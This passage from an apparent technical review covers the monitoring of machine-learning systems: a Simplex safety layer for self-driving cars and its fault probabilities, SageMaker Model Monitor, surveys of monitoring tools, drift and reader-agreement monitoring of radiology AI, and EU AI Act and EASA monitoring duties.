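where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, for instance, the method would be certain to detect anything at least half a metre tall at 30 metres. This gives a maximum safe speed, at which the car can still stop in time. If the neural network misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes to a full stop.

This design's weakness is that the car also stops for harmless objects beside its lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the two layers exchange information to avoid some of these stops.

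- When the safety layer rejects a planned action, it sends the obstacle's location to the planner and asks for another plan. If the new plan passes the check, the car follows it. Otherwise the car brakes.
- The safety layer receives the lane boundaries that the neural network has detected. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

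They tested the use of lane boundaries in the CARLA simulator, running each design ten times in each of two scenes. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded driving commands on an empty road and replayed them with a stationary obstacle present.

| Design | Runs with a collision, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in an adjacent lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
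| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex with lane boundaries | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The lane boundaries prevented most of the unnecessary stops without causing a collision. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, both safe designs stopped in front of it, which ended the run. The driving network used in CARLA can't accept instructions to replan, so the researchers tested replanning in another simulator, nuPlan, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. They have not yet tested both exchanges in the same driving system.

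The safety guarantee covers one kind of fault, a missed obstacle, and holds only under these conditions:

- The verification program never accepts an unsafe action.
- The car starts in a state from which the safety layer can keep it safe, and stays within the safety layer's limits.
- All the sensors work.
- Obstacles stand still or move away from the car.
- The lane boundaries are correct.

The fourth condition rules out pedestrians stepping into the road. Bansal and colleagues argue that motorways with separated traffic meet this condition well enough for the design to be useful there.

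The last condition is more debatable. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with wrong lane boundaries is unsafe anyway, because it may drift into oncoming traffic. But their own analysis shows that using the boundaries increases the risk when both detectors fail. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to unsafe driving, f₂ the same for a missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. If both faults occur, the probability of unsafe driving is

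- f₁ for Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with lane boundaries,
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ for the neural network alone.

With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.5 and f₃ = 0.4, these are 20%, 36% and 60%. How much the increase matters depends on how often the two faults coincide. The paper calls two functions independent if neither one's output feeds into the other, but such functions can still fail from a common cause. In the CARLA tests, a single network produced both the lane boundaries and the obstacle detections from the same camera and LiDAR data, so one fault in its shared layers could corrupt both.

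### SageMaker Model Monitor

Most commercial monitoring tools watch batches of data and leave the response to the customer. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe an early example, which Amazon launched in December 2019 for models that customers run on its cloud. It began with data drift, and by the end of 2020 it offered four kinds of monitoring:

- Data quality, which covers drift in the inputs and faults such as missing columns.
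- Model quality, which compares predictions with correct answers that the customer supplies later.
- Bias drift, which tracks differences in how the model treats groups of people.
- Feature attribution drift, which tracks changes in how strongly each input influences the predictions.

The service analyses data in hourly batches, so an alarm comes too late to block an individual prediction. Customers can add their own analyses, including rules about outputs, but these also run on stored data. To avoid alarms about trivial changes, the built-in drift tests check for evidence that two distributions differ by more than an amount the customer chooses.

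An alarm can notify an operator or start retraining automatically. In an example from Nigenda and colleagues, an alert about the wrong number of columns leads an operator to discover that another service has changed its data format. The quickest response may be to roll back the latest deployment. Automatic retraining would be a poor response here because the new model would learn from the faulty data.

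Retraining in response to alarms can still save money when the world has really changed. In a simulation, Nigenda and colleagues compared retraining at fixed intervals with retraining whenever the error over the last 100 cases passed a threshold. For the same number of retrainings, using the threshold kept the error clearly lower. But in the simulation, correct answers were available immediately and each retraining restored the model perfectly, and neither is true for a bank that waits a year for its answers.

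Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review of 60 monitoring tools still includes the service as one of four cloud providers' tools. The review lists it for traditional machine learning and deep learning, but not for generative AI.

### What tools and teams monitor

Reviews that cover company websites and reports as well as academic papers give a rough picture of practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 136 sources, 36 of them from outside formal academic publishing. It found that model performance and drift received much more attention than subjects such as fairness, and had more mature tools.

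The 2026 review covers 94 sources about systems in production, 57 of which are informal publications such as tool websites and preprints. The properties most often monitored are operational performance (such as speed and cost), input drift, safety and prediction drift. Concept drift is monitored least often, in only two sources.

The review does not count output checks separately, so it is harder to say how common they are. Four of the 15 monitored properties in the review are kinds of drift, and none is the plausibility of a single output. The closest are safety and the quality of generated text. But rule-based checks and evaluation by a language model are among the most prominent detection techniques, along with thresholds and measures of distance between distributions.

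Output checks seem to be most common in generative AI, where some tools automatically block or rewrite text that breaks a policy. These filters may not catch inaccurate text. For example, a safety filter would let through "You have 60 days to return the sofa" even if it were false, because it contains nothing harmful. For conventional models, the sources focus on data quality, drift and predictive performance.

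These counts show what people publish, not how many teams use each method. Tool websites make up 39 of the 94 sources, and a vendor may advertise a feature that few customers use. There is also little evidence that the tools work. Of the 78 sources that present a tool or method, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

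The review found that tools automate much of the work of collecting data, detecting problems and sending alerts, but that people still do much of the investigation and response. No source describes monitoring a whole system, from the incoming data to the effect on the business. An engineer who receives a drift alarm may therefore have to search several systems for its cause.

### Monitoring in radiology

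Brady and colleagues recommend that hospitals re-evaluate every AI model at least once a year, and sooner if the scanners, imaging protocols or patients change. Elsewhere in their statement, they ask only for a yearly review of whether a performance check is needed, which is a much weaker requirement. They also cite a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly assess the accuracy of their AI tools.

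For continuous monitoring, the statement suggests comparing the model's output with the radiologist's final report where possible. It describes a hypothetical hospital whose software for detecting bleeding in the brain gets worse. The hospital's records show that the problem affects only one CT scanner and began after a software upgrade. Comparison with the report does not suit most measurements, because radiologists can't easily repeat them for every patient. The statement also recommends tracking scans that the AI never processed, since a failed data transfer produces no output to check.

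The comparison becomes less reliable if radiologists start to copy the AI. The *FAMOS* study asked four readers at each trust to accept or reject the programs' findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement did not increase at one trust, but at the other the study's statistical model implies that it rose from about 70% to 83%. The readers may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have stopped checking carefully. The study could not distinguish these explanations because it had no correct answers to compare with the readers' decisions. If readers stopped checking carefully, a hospital that used agreement to measure accuracy would see apparent accuracy rise while errors went unnoticed.

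The study also tested for drift in the programs' findings, after adjusting for patients' age and sex. It detected four changes, such as one program reporting masses in the centre of the chest more often than expected. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the study tested many findings without correcting for the number of tests. It did not evaluate any corrective action, so it shows that hospitals can run such a monitor but not that doing so makes patients safer.

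The platform kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days. At one trust, the researchers tried to extract the data after that period and lost the records for both input and output drift. A hospital needs to keep its records for much longer to investigate a slow change.

### Legal and regulatory duties

The EU AI Act places its main monitoring duty on the provider, usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, in proportion to the risks, and to use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. The provider must base this work on a written plan. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform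 the provider and the authorities and suspend use. These duties take practical effect once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply.

The Act does not require a drift test or a plausibility check. A yearly audit might satisfy Article 72 for some products but be far too infrequent for others. But because the Act requires data collection throughout a product's lifetime, it is hard to justify relying only on tests done before release.

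The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) more specifically asks developers, in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning applications, to monitor whether inputs stay within the range and distribution for which they have established the system's performance. It also asks them to monitor whether outputs stay within specified performance limits, and to alert users when inputs or outputs go outside their limits. The paper is non-binding guidance. For the runway detector described earlier, an ODD monitor and an OOD monitor would address the request about inputs, but the request about outputs would need a separate check on the reported runway position.
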